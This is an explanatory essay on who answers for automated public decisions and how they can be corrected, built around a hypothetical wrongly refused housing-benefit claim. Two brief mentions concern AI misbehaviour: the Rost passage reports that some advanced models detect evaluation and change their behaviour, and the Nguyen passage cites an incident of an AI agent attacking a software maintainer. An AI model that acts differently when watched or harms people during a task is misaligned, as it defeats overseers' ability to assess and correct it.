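# Who answers for automated decisions, and how they can still be corrected

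## What does it mean to answer for a decision and to correct it?

Public authorities and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a flat, a loan, a visa or a job. Researchers call this automated decision-making. The term covers both programs that decide on their own and programs whose output an official uses in deciding (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*). When such a decision is wrong, someone should have to explain it, and someone should be able to correct it. These are separate tasks, and software can make both harder.

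### A refused claim

Suppose Ms Adler earns 1,200 a month in a part-time job and applies for housing benefit. Under the statute, anyone whose income has averaged less than 1,500 a month over the past three months has a right to the benefit, so she qualifies. Two weeks later she receives a refusal.

The refusal was made in steps, or decision layers. Parliament wrote the statute and left open how to count a month's income. A software company settled this in the rule specification, the exact instructions that a program can execute. The program adds up every wage report that employers have filed for the applicant over the three months and divides the total by three. The tax authority supplied the data. Ms Adler's employer had filed one month's wages under a wrong tax code and filed them again a week later, so her record held four reports of 1,200 instead of three, and the program calculated an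 average of 1,600. A statistical model, which the same company had trained on old fraud cases, compared that figure with the 1,200 she had declared and gave her claim a risk score of 74 out of 100. A manager in the benefits office had set the threshold at 70, and the system marks every claim above it for refusal. The official who had to confirm the refusal had sixty such claims on his screen that day, with the scores but without the wage reports, and he confirmed it. The standard letter explained the refusal in one sentence, which said that her income did not match official records. She has a month to appeal to a tribunal.

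Nobody here did anything outrageous. The employer rightly corrected its own mistake, and the company's analyst never considered that wages might be filed twice.

The company is the provider of the system and the benefits office is its deployer. The official had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority, meaning actual control over the result, lay mostly with the people who wrote the specification and chose the threshold. Discretion often moves towards a system's designers in this way. *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* (Santoro, 2026) describes the same position in government systems generally, where the human reviewer often comes in only after others have fixed the objectives and constraints. It therefore makes little sense to look for the error only at the point where the official clicked. Cobbe, Lee and Singh borrow a longer view from English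 judges who review administrative decisions. They treat a decision as a process that starts when somebody commissions the system and runs on to the decision's effects and any later investigation.

### Answering for it

Accountability has many definitions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of the term across disciplines, reports that Kaba's review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Most work on automated decisions uses the definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

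In Ms Adler's appeal, the benefits office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The office has to explain how it reached a figure of 1,600. The tribunal can ask why there are four wage reports for three months, and can judge the refusal unlawful. It can then impose a consequence by ordering the office to pay.

Bovens insists on that last part. In his view, the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but still often obtain redress. His definition excludes some things that people loosely call accountability. If the benefits office published its source code, it would be transparent, but no particular forum would have to examine the code and the office would not have to defend it. A minister who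 orders the office to raise the threshold controls the office but does not call it to account, because nobody has had to justify anything.

Forums and actors form an accountability chain. Bovens describes the political one, in which voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, so the official answers to his manager, the office to the minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to voters. The provider doesn't fit neatly into this chain. It must answer to the office as the contract requires, but may not have to answer to parliament or Ms Adler at all. With so many contributors, it can also be hard to identify one who should answer, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands.

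An institution can be accountable to one forum and not to another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites Grant and Keohane's finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A benefits office could likewise satisfy its minister every quarter on costs and caseload, yet have nothing useful to tell Ms Adler.

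People confuse accountability with causal contribution, moral blame and legal liability. Causal contribution is the broadest of the three. The employer's second filing helped cause the refusal, but the employer doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Moral blame is narrower. The analyst who overlooked repeated filings may deserve very little blame, but the company must still explain the specification to the office. Legal liability is about who must pay or be penalised under the law. An insurer could settle Ms Adler's claim for damages without anyone giving an explanation.

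Some moral philosophers would object to separating blame from accountability so sharply. On one prominent view, which Lechterman sets out, people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. Lechterman contrasts this with Helen Nissenbaum's position, in her study of accountability in a computerised society, that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology has done. Nissenbaum's version is more useful for institutions. A tribunal needs an explanation to find out what went wrong, so it could never begin a case like this if it had to establish blame before it could demand that explanation.

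But accountability cannot determine what a standard should be. Its main job, Lechterman argues, is to check conduct against standards that people have already settled. The tribunal can establish that 1,600 is the wrong average, but not whether a score of 70 is a fair point at which to refuse people housing money.

### When nobody can find out

Accounting for a decision requires that someone can find out how it was made. A decision is opaque when the people who need to know this cannot find out. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies.

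One is secrecy. The provider might refuse to show the tribunal its model because the model is a trade secret. Cobbe, Lee and Singh mention a similar case, in which an Australian applicant could not learn how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. Officials also defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of New York City's school officials, who cite both reasons for not disclosing how their admissions lottery works.

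A forum with enough power can order an organisation to disclose what it has kept secret. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about nH Predict, an algorithm at the centre of a dispute over refused cover for nursing and rehabilitation. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that the order covered policies, training materials, employee performance records and the workings of the company's AI review board. Most of this is ordinary office paperwork, and anyone trying to find out why cover was refused may learn more from the instructions to staff than from the mathematics.

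Burrell's next source of opacity is lack of expertise. In this case, the provider hands over everything, but nobody on the tribunal can understand it. An independent expert solves this problem if someone pays for one.

The remaining source is the complexity of the model itself. The expert can read every line and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why the score was 74 and not 60, because it results from thousands of small numerical weights combined. Disclosure does not help here. But the expert could rerun Ms Adler's claim without the duplicate wage report and see whether the score fell below 70, which may be all the tribunal needs.

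People who defend an opaque system often cite its complexity when the real obstacle is secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the owner gave access. The most advanced AI models are a harder problem, he adds, because some detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even an overseer with full access remains uncertain. A benefits score is far from presenting that difficulty. Rost also rates six oversight arrangements, but the ratings are his own judgements, and he offers them as hypotheses.

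Cobbe, Lee and Singh add a source of opacity that Burrell's scheme leaves out. Unwitting opacity, as they call it, arises when the people who design and run a system do not think to record its organisational side. If the manager who chose 70 did not write down the reason and has since changed jobs, neither a court order nor an expert will recover it.

### Putting it right

Corrective options are the ways to correct a decision or a system that are still available at a given time without too much expense or disruption. There were several on the day of the refusal. The official could have asked for the wage reports. Ms Adler could appeal, the manager could raise the threshold, and the provider could rewrite the specification. If the office still had trained staff, it could also switch off the model and let them decide. A working alternative like this is called a fallback. Some of these options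 expire. The right to appeal lapses after a month, and the fallback is lost when the last experienced caseworker retires.

Case correction means putting right one decision about one person, while system correction means changing, suspending or withdrawing the system that makes the decisions. Either can easily happen without the other. Suppose the tribunal finds for Ms Adler and the office pays her. The specification still counts repeated filings twice, so next month the same thing happens to somebody else. Suppose instead that an engineer finds and fixes the double counting in June. Every claim from then on is decided correctly, but nobody reopens the refusals from January to May. Ms Adler, who did not appeal because the letter told her nothing she could argue with, still owes her landlord three months' rent.

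Research on public services makes a similar distinction. Cranefield and Oren cite Gibbons's list of four remedies: redress of the error, sanctions on those responsible, compensation for the harm, and a guarantee of non-repetition through better rules, training and monitoring. Redress and compensation put right Ms Adler's case. Only the guarantee requires anyone to change the specification, and it takes the longest.

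Some writers might call the availability of such options "corrective optionality", but that is not a settled term. Contestability is a related concept. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, it means that a system of governance permits public challenge and responds to it. The closest match is a pair of concepts in Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI. "Authoritative corrigibility" is an institution's capacity to link a well-founded challenge with a decision that can change practice. "Retained option value" is the practical room an institution still has to change course after committing itself to a technology.

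Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. At the first, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital can't safely run the service without it. The second could easily switch to a different system, but no responsible body has to consider even a well-supported complaint. Institutional agency, the capacity of people in an organisation to set, understand, refuse and reverse its decisions, requires both the authority to act and a workable alternative to the system.

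Tran is also strict about what counts as an alternative. A tested transfer of the data, a funded plan for keeping the service running, and staff who still know the work are good evidence that an institution could leave its supplier. A contractual right to terminate or a list of other vendors is weaker evidence. These criteria come from a conceptual review, and Tran concedes that existing national indicators largely do not measure how correction and exit work in practice.

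### Two claims

Much of the worry about automated decisions rests on two claims. The first is that automation breaks the chain of accountability, so that when a decision harms someone, no forum can trace it to a person or organisation that must answer for it. The second is that this break leaves fewer ways to correct the decision.

Some evidence supports the claim about the chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that when automated systems fail, investigators repeatedly find that organisations that met every formal requirement cannot reconstruct how the decision was made. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go much further, arguing that some combinations of people, systems and institutions leave no one who could answer for a decision, and that no effort helps while the combination lasts. They based their framework on 15 papers and 27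 interviews with AI professionals. When they applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks), they found 17 of the framework's 20 conditions. But they chose OpenClaw partly because of a public incident in which an agent had attacked a software maintainer, so the count does not show how common such combinations are.

By contrast, Kroll argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that the creators, operators and controllers of computer systems can and must answer for the outcomes. The two positions are closer than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible once the arrangement changes, and a legislature can change it. A statute that made the benefits office answer for everything its software does, regardless of who wrote the software, would give Ms Adler someone to question, but it would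 not by itself enable the office to explain the decision.

The claim about correction is highly plausible, but Tran's hospitals show that it is not true by definition. If nobody can establish that the double counting came from the specification, nobody knows what to repair, and the tribunal can at best keep repaying claimants one at a time. But a committee with full authority may have no means of replacing a system, and an institution with good alternatives may have nobody whose job is to choose one. The two failures can also share a cause. An office that dismisses its caseworkers to save money loses the people who could have explained its decisions and taken over from the software. Evidence for the claim would have to show that corrections became impossible or came late because nobody could trace the decision, not just that the two failures occurred together.

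## Where does a decision go when software takes it over?

Other people had settled almost everything about Ms Adler's claim before it reached an official. In the 1960s, the official would have settled most of it himself. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what each of them gets. In 1980 he argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become the public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

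*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to such officials in the Netherlands once computers arrived. It covers only "decision-making factories", large agencies that handle thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. It distinguishes three types of agency.

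| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| What it does | Registers data | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process and the contact with citizens |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Who holds the organisation together | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion the law leaves to the agency | Ample | Little | None |
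| Boundaries with other organisations | Strict | Strict | Fluid |

The "none" in the system-level column applies only to routine cases, since a complaint or an objection still brings in a specialist. Ms Adler's benefits office is a screen-level bureaucracy because an official has to confirm each refusal.

### Student grants

The Dutch state used to give scholarships to talented students without money, and officials at the State Student Grants Department decided who qualified. If the parents were shopkeepers without proper accounts, the officials estimated their income. The officials knew many of the applicants, who came back every year, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be petty. A woman might get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could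 pay for his own education.

The first computers came in the mid-1960s and did little more than store records and print the officials' decisions. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. To print standard letters, the department had to sort its decisions into fixed categories. It could then assess more and more applications by a standard method, and because that method determined exactly which facts were needed, the department could standardise how it collected them too. The growing number of applicants added to the pressure to standardise. By the early 1980s the officials still formally assessed each application, but in practice they could do little except press a button to accept or reject what the computer proposed.

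In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, and a new agency, the Informatiseringsbank, took over. Its staff typed the students' forms into a computer, which calculated the result and printed the letter. A person considered an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Students complained a great deal and the staff disliked the work, which had become a conveyor belt, so the agency reorganised again around 1996. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, the system took income figures from the tax authority, and the typists' jobs began to disappear as well.

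### Traffic fines

Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands, and several people might judge the same offence. A police officer stopped the car and gave the driver a warning or a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the driver didn't pay, a public prosecutor looked at the case afresh and could propose a different amount or drop it. If the prosecutor persisted, the case went to court. The officer, the prosecutor and the court could all ask why the driver had been speeding and whether anyone had been in danger.

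In 1990 the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system at the same time. Now a camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and the computers of a central collection agency, the CJIB, generate the fine and send it out. The amount depends only on the speed. A person first looks at the case when the driver appeals, which few drivers do. Even on appeal, fewer circumstances can reduce the fine than before. Drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law did not permit the reduction and the agency had no means of making it. In the early years, the notice also omitted the agency's telephone number.

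Officials lost discretion to changes in the law as well as to software. In both cases, the legislature replaced a law that let officials use their judgment with one that told them exactly what to do. Such a law is far easier to program because it already consists of conditions and consequences, and an agency that has bought the software will press for more laws of that kind. Bovens and Zouridis describe the legal changes and the software as reinforcing each other, so we cannot tell from their cases how much discretion officials would have kept if only the law or only the software had changed. They also report that ministers and parliament approved the changes in law and the spending on computers without openly debating whether the transformation was desirable.

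### The people who write the rules

Bovens and Zouridis's main finding is that discretion moves to the people who turn the law into decision trees. Even a detailed statute contains terms too vague for a program, so somebody has to define them. The designers at the student grants agency built one reading of the travel expenses rules into the system, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. When a designer misreads a rule, everyone with the same facts gets the same wrong decision, whereas an official's misreading affects only his own cases. The analyst who decided how to count Ms Adler's monthly income had this kind of discretion, although no one in the company would have called the choice a policy decision.

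When officials decided cases themselves, a superior signed their decisions and a court could review them one by one. These controls don't fit the designers, who never decide individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis regard designing the software as a form of legislation, so they want parliament to examine how a new law will be translated into software before it takes effect. They also propose regular inspections, perhaps by the national audit office, and publication of the decision trees so that citizens and interest groups can challenge them. Neither of their case studies tested these proposals. Almost two decades later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) noted in *Automated Discretion* that nobody had systematically explored whether democratic checks on developers had become any stronger.

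Other technical staff had meanwhile joined the designers. The CJIB had a small group of software developers in a separate building who thought up new applications and links between systems and periodically presented them to management. The Dutch tax authority employed data analysts who searched its records for patterns that might point to fraud, and for taxpayers whose returns it could safely accept without a check. Neither group handled individual cases, but the analysts' work affected whose return an official would examine.

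Automated decisions had also begun to rely on the results of earlier ones. The office that pays Dutch child benefit learns of a birth from the municipality's records and prepares the application itself, so in a standard case the parents only check it. Computers decided 77 per cent of these cases in 2014. The result then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. Computers also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million income tax returns that people file each year, and the income they established went into a national database that other authorities used for their own schemes. Taxpayers could correct the pre-filled return before they signed it, but any error they missed carried over to offices that had never calculated their income. Some systems could not delete a retracted decision once it was recorded as a code, so the only technical alternative was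 to attach a note that it was wrong.

### Better decisions, up to a point

Automating decisions has considerable advantages. The outcome no longer depends on whether an official looks out of the window to see if a student came by car, or assumes that women can sew. Automated decisions are also quicker and need less paperwork. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply legal rules to the facts of a case.

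Bovens and Zouridis report in a footnote that most of the errors in the same study occurred where the system supported only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily, a tendency now known as automation bias. They suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the worst of their three types. This challenges the view that having an official sign off on a computer's proposal is the cautious compromise. However, this is one study of rule-based systems from a quarter of a century ago, and it provides little evidence about a statistical risk score like Ms Adler's.

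A decision can also be legally correct but unfair, like the fine for the driver who passed the place where a sign should have been. Bovens and Zouridis consider this a new kind of arbitrariness, caused by excessive rigidity rather than by partiality, as the old kind was. They would restore some discretion by giving agencies hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust.

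### Do officials always lose their discretion?

Automation does not always remove officials' discretion, and sometimes it only appears to. Zouridis and colleagues review several studies that complicate the original account. In one of them, Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found that officials in highly automated agencies still had room to interpret and choose, but that the software concealed it. An official may have no influence on how the program treats the answers on a form and still have to decide which answer to enter, such as whether a claimant lives alone if her partner stays four nights a week.

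The best numbers come from *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021), a survey of inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority in autumn 2018. The authority was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered what they had observed in, say, a restaurant kitchen, and the system generated a verdict, which could include a fine. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 worked with the system.

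De Boer and Raaphorst asked the inspectors how far they agreed that the enforcement policy felt like a harness in which they couldn't easily move. Those who used INSPECT reported somewhat less freedom (a standardised effect of −0.086), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.069). INSPECT users also enforced the rules more strictly, but they were no less inclined to explain the rules or weigh mitigating circumstances. They took more account of other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors, though this result was not significant either. The loss of perceived freedom did not explain the changes in behaviour.

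This is weak evidence that automation takes discretion away. The effects are small, and a single question about a harness measures how free people feel rather than their actual freedom. The survey also compares people at one moment, so the inspectors who received INSPECT may have differed from the others from the start. In April 2019 the responsible minister stopped the system's development because of its cost and poor management.

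Officials don't always defer to a machine, either. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, found that they followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might well reject bad advice, but they are unlikely to when their own intuition is wrong in the same way. The civil servants who relied too heavily on expert systems may have behaved differently because they had no intuition about the case to compare with the program's advice, and an official who sees only a score also has no such intuition.

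Automation probably removes most discretion where the law is exact and the data come from other computers, as with speeding fines, and less where an inspector still has to visit a kitchen to judge whether it is clean. Even there, software may select which kitchens the inspector visits. In the Netherlands, tax officials still have discretion over the returns of small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm selects the returns they see.

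### Who signs and who decides

Zouridis and colleagues point out that the formal structure of authority stays the same when software takes over decisions, and that a minister or senior manager must still approve every new application or link between agencies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole explain how someone can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority passes to whoever has the information.

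In their model a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several, or none. At first neither knows which projects are any good. Each can make an effort to find out, and the effort succeeds with probability E for the superior and e for the subordinate. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best and ignores any other advice. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the project he likes best and she accepts it, because a blind choice could turn out far worse. So the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. The superior can expect a gain of

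E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

minus the cost of her effort. Here B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. The closer their interests, the less she loses by signing what he puts in front of her.

Ms Adler's official had sixty claims to review. Suppose he had time to investigate six of them properly, so that E is 0.1. The system marks every claim, so e is effectively 1, and its result stands in nine cases out of ten. The figure would be the same whether he was lazy or conscientious but short of time. It is reasonable for him to confirm the other 54 claims as long as the system is right more often than he would be by guessing, and a memo urging him to take more care would change nothing. Giving him fewer claims or the wage reports would help. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among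 the things that give real authority to subordinates.

Their subordinate is a person with interests of his own, whereas software carries out other people's choices. Those people have the most real authority when the system also selects the options. For example, a housing manager has one vacant flat and forty eligible households. The system shows her three, and she reads all three files carefully and signs for the family with the sick child. She turned down two households, but the system excluded thirty-seven. Those may include a family in greater need, but she couldn't tell that from her screen. She did use her own judgement, but whoever chose the criteria for the shortlist made most of the decision.

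### When the supplier sets the limits

The designers of a housing system at least work from the agency's own rules. An agency that buys a general-purpose language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can draft advice on almost anything, also gets judgements that the supplier made for all its customers. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tries to measure how far these judgements restrict the advice. The term refers to the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce after the supplier has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. Park argues that a customer's instructions can influence the advice within that range but cannot extend the range.

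Park wrote twenty business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food producer's tests show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the source. Park put every dilemma to each model fifty times in neutral words and fifty times under each of three kinds of pressure towards the less cautious option: shareholder demands, competition and the threat of bankruptcy. A reversal means a model that had mostly recommended the cautious option no longer did so.

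| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured caution at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before the additional training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT (gpt-5-mini) | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude (Haiku 4.5) | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The comparison between the two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, is the most informative because only the training differs. In a second experiment, both versions ranked the claims of five groups in decisions such as cutting costs. Before the training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. The rankings remained about as lopsided, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another.

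Park also has a mathematical account of why a strong habit is hard to reverse. It assumes that training lets a model's behaviour move only a limited distance from its usual pattern. If the model normally recommends caution with probability p, the distance to an even split is

½ ln(0.5 / p) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p)).

This is 0.51 when p is 0.90 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so the last few percentage points matter a great deal. But nobody outside the supplier can observe the limit, and the evidence that it exists comes from the reversals, since the formula does not prove it.

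The reversals can be read in other ways. Even in the dilemmas where the untrained Llama leaned towards caution, it chose the cautious option only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a sentence about bankruptcy could easily change its choice. This may be indecision more than flexibility. Park claims that better instructions cannot solve the problem, but deliberately kept the instructions simple and so never put that claim to a hard test. The models were also small. And a company might prefer a system that won't choose to sell contaminated food because money is short.

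The difference between the two commercial models is harder to explain away. When the dilemma involved harm to third parties, GPT reversed its advice under pressure in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent. An organisation that switched between them could therefore get different advice on the same file without anyone changing a rule. Park recommends testing a model on such dilemmas before relying on it, and again after every update. A benefits office would have to draw the dilemmas from its own casework. For example, it could present a claimant whose declared income differs from the official record and let the model recommend either refusing the claim or phoning the employer.

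## Why does it become hard to say who is responsible?

A legislature, an employer, the tax authority, a software company, a manager and an official all contributed to the decision to refuse Ms Adler, and each could truthfully say that the others did most of it. Helen Nissenbaum anticipated such excuses in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the barriers to examine how they apply to software that learns from data.

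### Four barriers

One barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum observed that the people who directly cause an accident often did not make the important decisions. Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of teaching cases from the University of Texas, applies her barriers to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. The fault in such a machine may lie in the code, the hardware or their interaction, and different people work on each. Even within one software company, several groups write different parts of a program, and nobody makes all the decisions.

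Another barrier is the habit of blaming bugs. Programmers often describe bugs as unavoidable in any large program, which suggests that nobody could have prevented a particular one. Suppose the company tells the tribunal that the double counting was a bug and that all software has bugs. This is true, but the tribunal still doesn't know whether someone should have tested what happens when an employer files wages twice. Fewer errors are also unavoidable as tools improve. Cooper and colleagues point out that once programmers have tools that find a certain kind of error, leaving it in starts to look negligent.

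People also use the computer as a scapegoat. When a computer takes over a task from someone in a position of responsibility, people tend to blame it as they would have blamed that person, and then stop looking for anyone else. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. If a clerk tells Ms Adler that the system refused her claim, he is right about the cause but leaves out the manager who chose a threshold of 70.

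The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do, typically in a licence that the customer accepts by clicking a button. The benefits office might have accepted a licence that bars it from inspecting the model or claiming damages for wrong scores. The contract would then protect the company even if everyone knew who made the mistake.

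### Software that learns from data

In 1996 most programs followed rules that somebody had written. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and more people help build it. One group defines the task and collects the data, another chooses the type of model, a third trains many versions and picks the best, and others monitor it in use. An imbalance in the data may become worse when the developers select a version. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained for general use, such as Google's language model BERT, and adapt it to a purpose its makers never considered. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harm through these steps as a solvable technical problem.

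Blaming a "bug" becomes more plausible with a statistical system, because some error is normal. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. It would be wrong about 600 of every 10,000 patients. The developers never promised better accuracy, and if the model made no mistakes on its training data, they would suspect that it had memorised the examples. So each of those 600 patients may be told that the program is working as expected.

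But the developers and the hospital decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and perhaps that no doctor needed to check the negative results. They can be asked to justify those decisions even though nobody could have predicted which patients would get a wrong result. Cooper and colleagues also note that a company can switch between two excuses. If a patient won't accept the program's average performance as an answer, the company calls her case a bug. If she won't accept that either, it replies that the program is within its specified error rate.

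Companies can also blame mathematics. When critics found bias in the COMPAS risk scores, the owner, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias, instead of admitting a mistake. The definitions are indeed incompatible, but someone at the company still had to choose one. Developers can also blame chance, because changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably alter how well a model detects tumours. But a developer who knows this can train the model several times and report how much the results vary.

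Companies sometimes blame the user instead. Cooper and colleagues say this has happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Ownership has also become a stronger barrier, since providers now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors from examining their systems. But none of the barriers is permanent. Many computer scientists traced unfair discrimination to biased data and developed training methods to counter it, rather than dismissing it as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning. Developers can now expect to be asked about it.

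### What each contract hides

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) for the point that, as AI systems become more modular, responsibility for building and running them falls on many organisations instead of one.

Suppose the benefits office starts using a language model to draft its letters. One company, the provider, trained the model. A second, the host, runs it on its own servers, and a third, the integrator, builds it into the office's software and writes the model's instructions. The office is the deployer. A letter then wrongly tells a claimant that she cannot appeal. The provider knows how often the model invented legal rules in tests, the host has a record of which version was running, the integrator knows the instructions, and the office knows the claimant. Somebody would need all this information to explain the letter. But the office has a contract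 only with the integrator, and can demand only what that contract entitles it to.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses a system may not learn about its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when their products are combined. For example, the model might always put the right to appeal in the last paragraph of a letter, while the integrator's template cuts every letter off after 200 words. Each would pass its own tests, so neither company would have anything to disclose.

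The same analysis proposes sharing responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while still holding the user of the system responsible. This is a sensible way to divide the costs. But nobody can apply it until the contracting organisations have shared the necessary information with each other, and the claimant has only a month to appeal. She therefore needs one organisation that is obliged to answer her from the start, regardless of what it later recovers from its suppliers.

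*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a public employee who uses a program to rank job applicants. She says truthfully that it seemed the best method in the time she had, but that answer may be of no use to a rejected applicant. Nobody had taught the employee that the program was unsuitable for that post. Her managers pressed her to use it, but neither they nor the developer owe the applicant an explanation. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that this kind of answerability exists only formally. They also doubt that the problem is unique to AI, since many other forms of delegation produce it.

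It is less clear how much information is lost in real supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that researchers have documented few of the relationships between these organisations, so most of the argument rests on how contracts and trade secrets usually work.

### The responsibility gap

The four barriers and the contracts make a responsible person hard to find. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes the more radical claim that with some machines there is no such person.

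He starts from ordinary objects. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do and so gives her control over it, and responsibility passes to her along with the control. Matthias argues that learning machines disrupt this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

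1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. Some machines continue to learn in use, and so change the rules by which they act after leaving the factory.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do in a particular situation, so neither has enough control over it.
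4. Nobody else has enough control either.
5. Therefore, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what the machine does in such situations.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but could not have predicted this delay. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the responsibility gap.

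The third premise is the weakest. The manufacturer could not foresee this particular delay, but it knew that a machine that learns by trial and error makes errors, and it could have set a maximum waiting time. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In another example, a program diagnoses lung cancer where there is no specialist. Its programmer has deliberately made it more likely to alarm healthy people than to miss a tumour. This was probably the right choice, but because he made it, a patient who had a false alarm could reasonably ask him about it.

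The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. The program that averaged Ms Adler's wages followed explicit rules, which Matthias says people can inspect and correct at any time. The fraud model learned from old cases, but unless it keeps learning in use, the office can test it before relying on it. Hardly anything in her refusal depends on a machine that changed its own behaviour.

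### Four gaps, or none?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the philosophers who have replied to Matthias into those who doubt that the gap exists, those who accept it but aren't worried, and those who accept it and are worried. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are worried, but they think Matthias described only one of four gaps (*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

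| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to each other | A doctor can't tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to a public forum | A government relies on a private system that outsiders can hardly examine |
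| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager considers only the technical benefits of a product |

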